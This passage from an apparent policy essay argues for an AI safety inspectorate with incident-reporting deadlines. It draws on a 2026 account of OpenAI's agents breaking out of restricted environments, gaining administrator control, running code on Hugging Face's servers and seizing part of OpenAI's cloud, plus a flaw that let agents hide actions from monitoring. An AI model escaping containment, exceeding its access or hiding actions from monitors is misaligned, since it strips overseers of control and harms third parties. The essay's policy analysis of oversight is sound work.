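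OpenAI also decided for itself what to pause and when to resume. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training continued throughout the August hold. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place, but no outsider with any authority had checked whether the restart was premature. The September escape followed within weeks. It may have had nothing to do with that run, so it does not prove that OpenAI restarted too early.

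OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October and announced this three weeks later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then METR and Redwood had reported other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes. Like OpenAI, a company under a prohibition notice has to judge whether it has removed the danger, but it commits a crime if it restarts too early.

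A developer can also weaken or drop a voluntary policy. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but weakened that promise in February 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. A developer that fears falling behind its rivals has a reason to do the same. An inspectorate could reduce that fear by applying the same rule to every developer.

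### What an inspectorate would have known

The second objection is more serious. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until four days later. An inspectorate that relied on OpenAI's reports could not have known more than OpenAI did.

But OpenAI had the evidence well before understanding it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. Whether an inspectorate would have heard about them depends on what the law required developers to report, and how soon.

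SB 53 would not have helped, because most of its reportable incidents require an injury or a catastrophe. A different law could require developers to report whenever an agent gains administrator-level control of their systems. OpenAI's staff confirmed such a compromise on 5 July. Under a 24-hour deadline, an inspector would have received the report by 6 July, the day before the tests resumed. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, three days before agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers. Under California's 15-day deadline, the report could have arrived as late as 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

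An inspector who received the report in time might still have let the tests go ahead. OpenAI could have truthfully said that it had rebuilt the server and blocked the known flaws. Only a specialist who distrusted the repair and asked for a test of it could have discovered that this was not enough. Before resuming training in October, OpenAI ran such a test itself by setting teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. An inspector could have demanded the same exercise in July, though it might not have found the right flaw in time.

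Hugging Face could also have reported the break-in to an inspectorate, giving it a source that OpenAI lacked. When the two companies shared their findings on 20 July, Hugging Face said that its investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's server. If Hugging Face already had that clue on 16 July, an inspector who could demand records from both companies might have connected the break-in to OpenAI within a day or two. On 19 July, while the tests were still running, agents took control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems, which an order on 18 July could have prevented.
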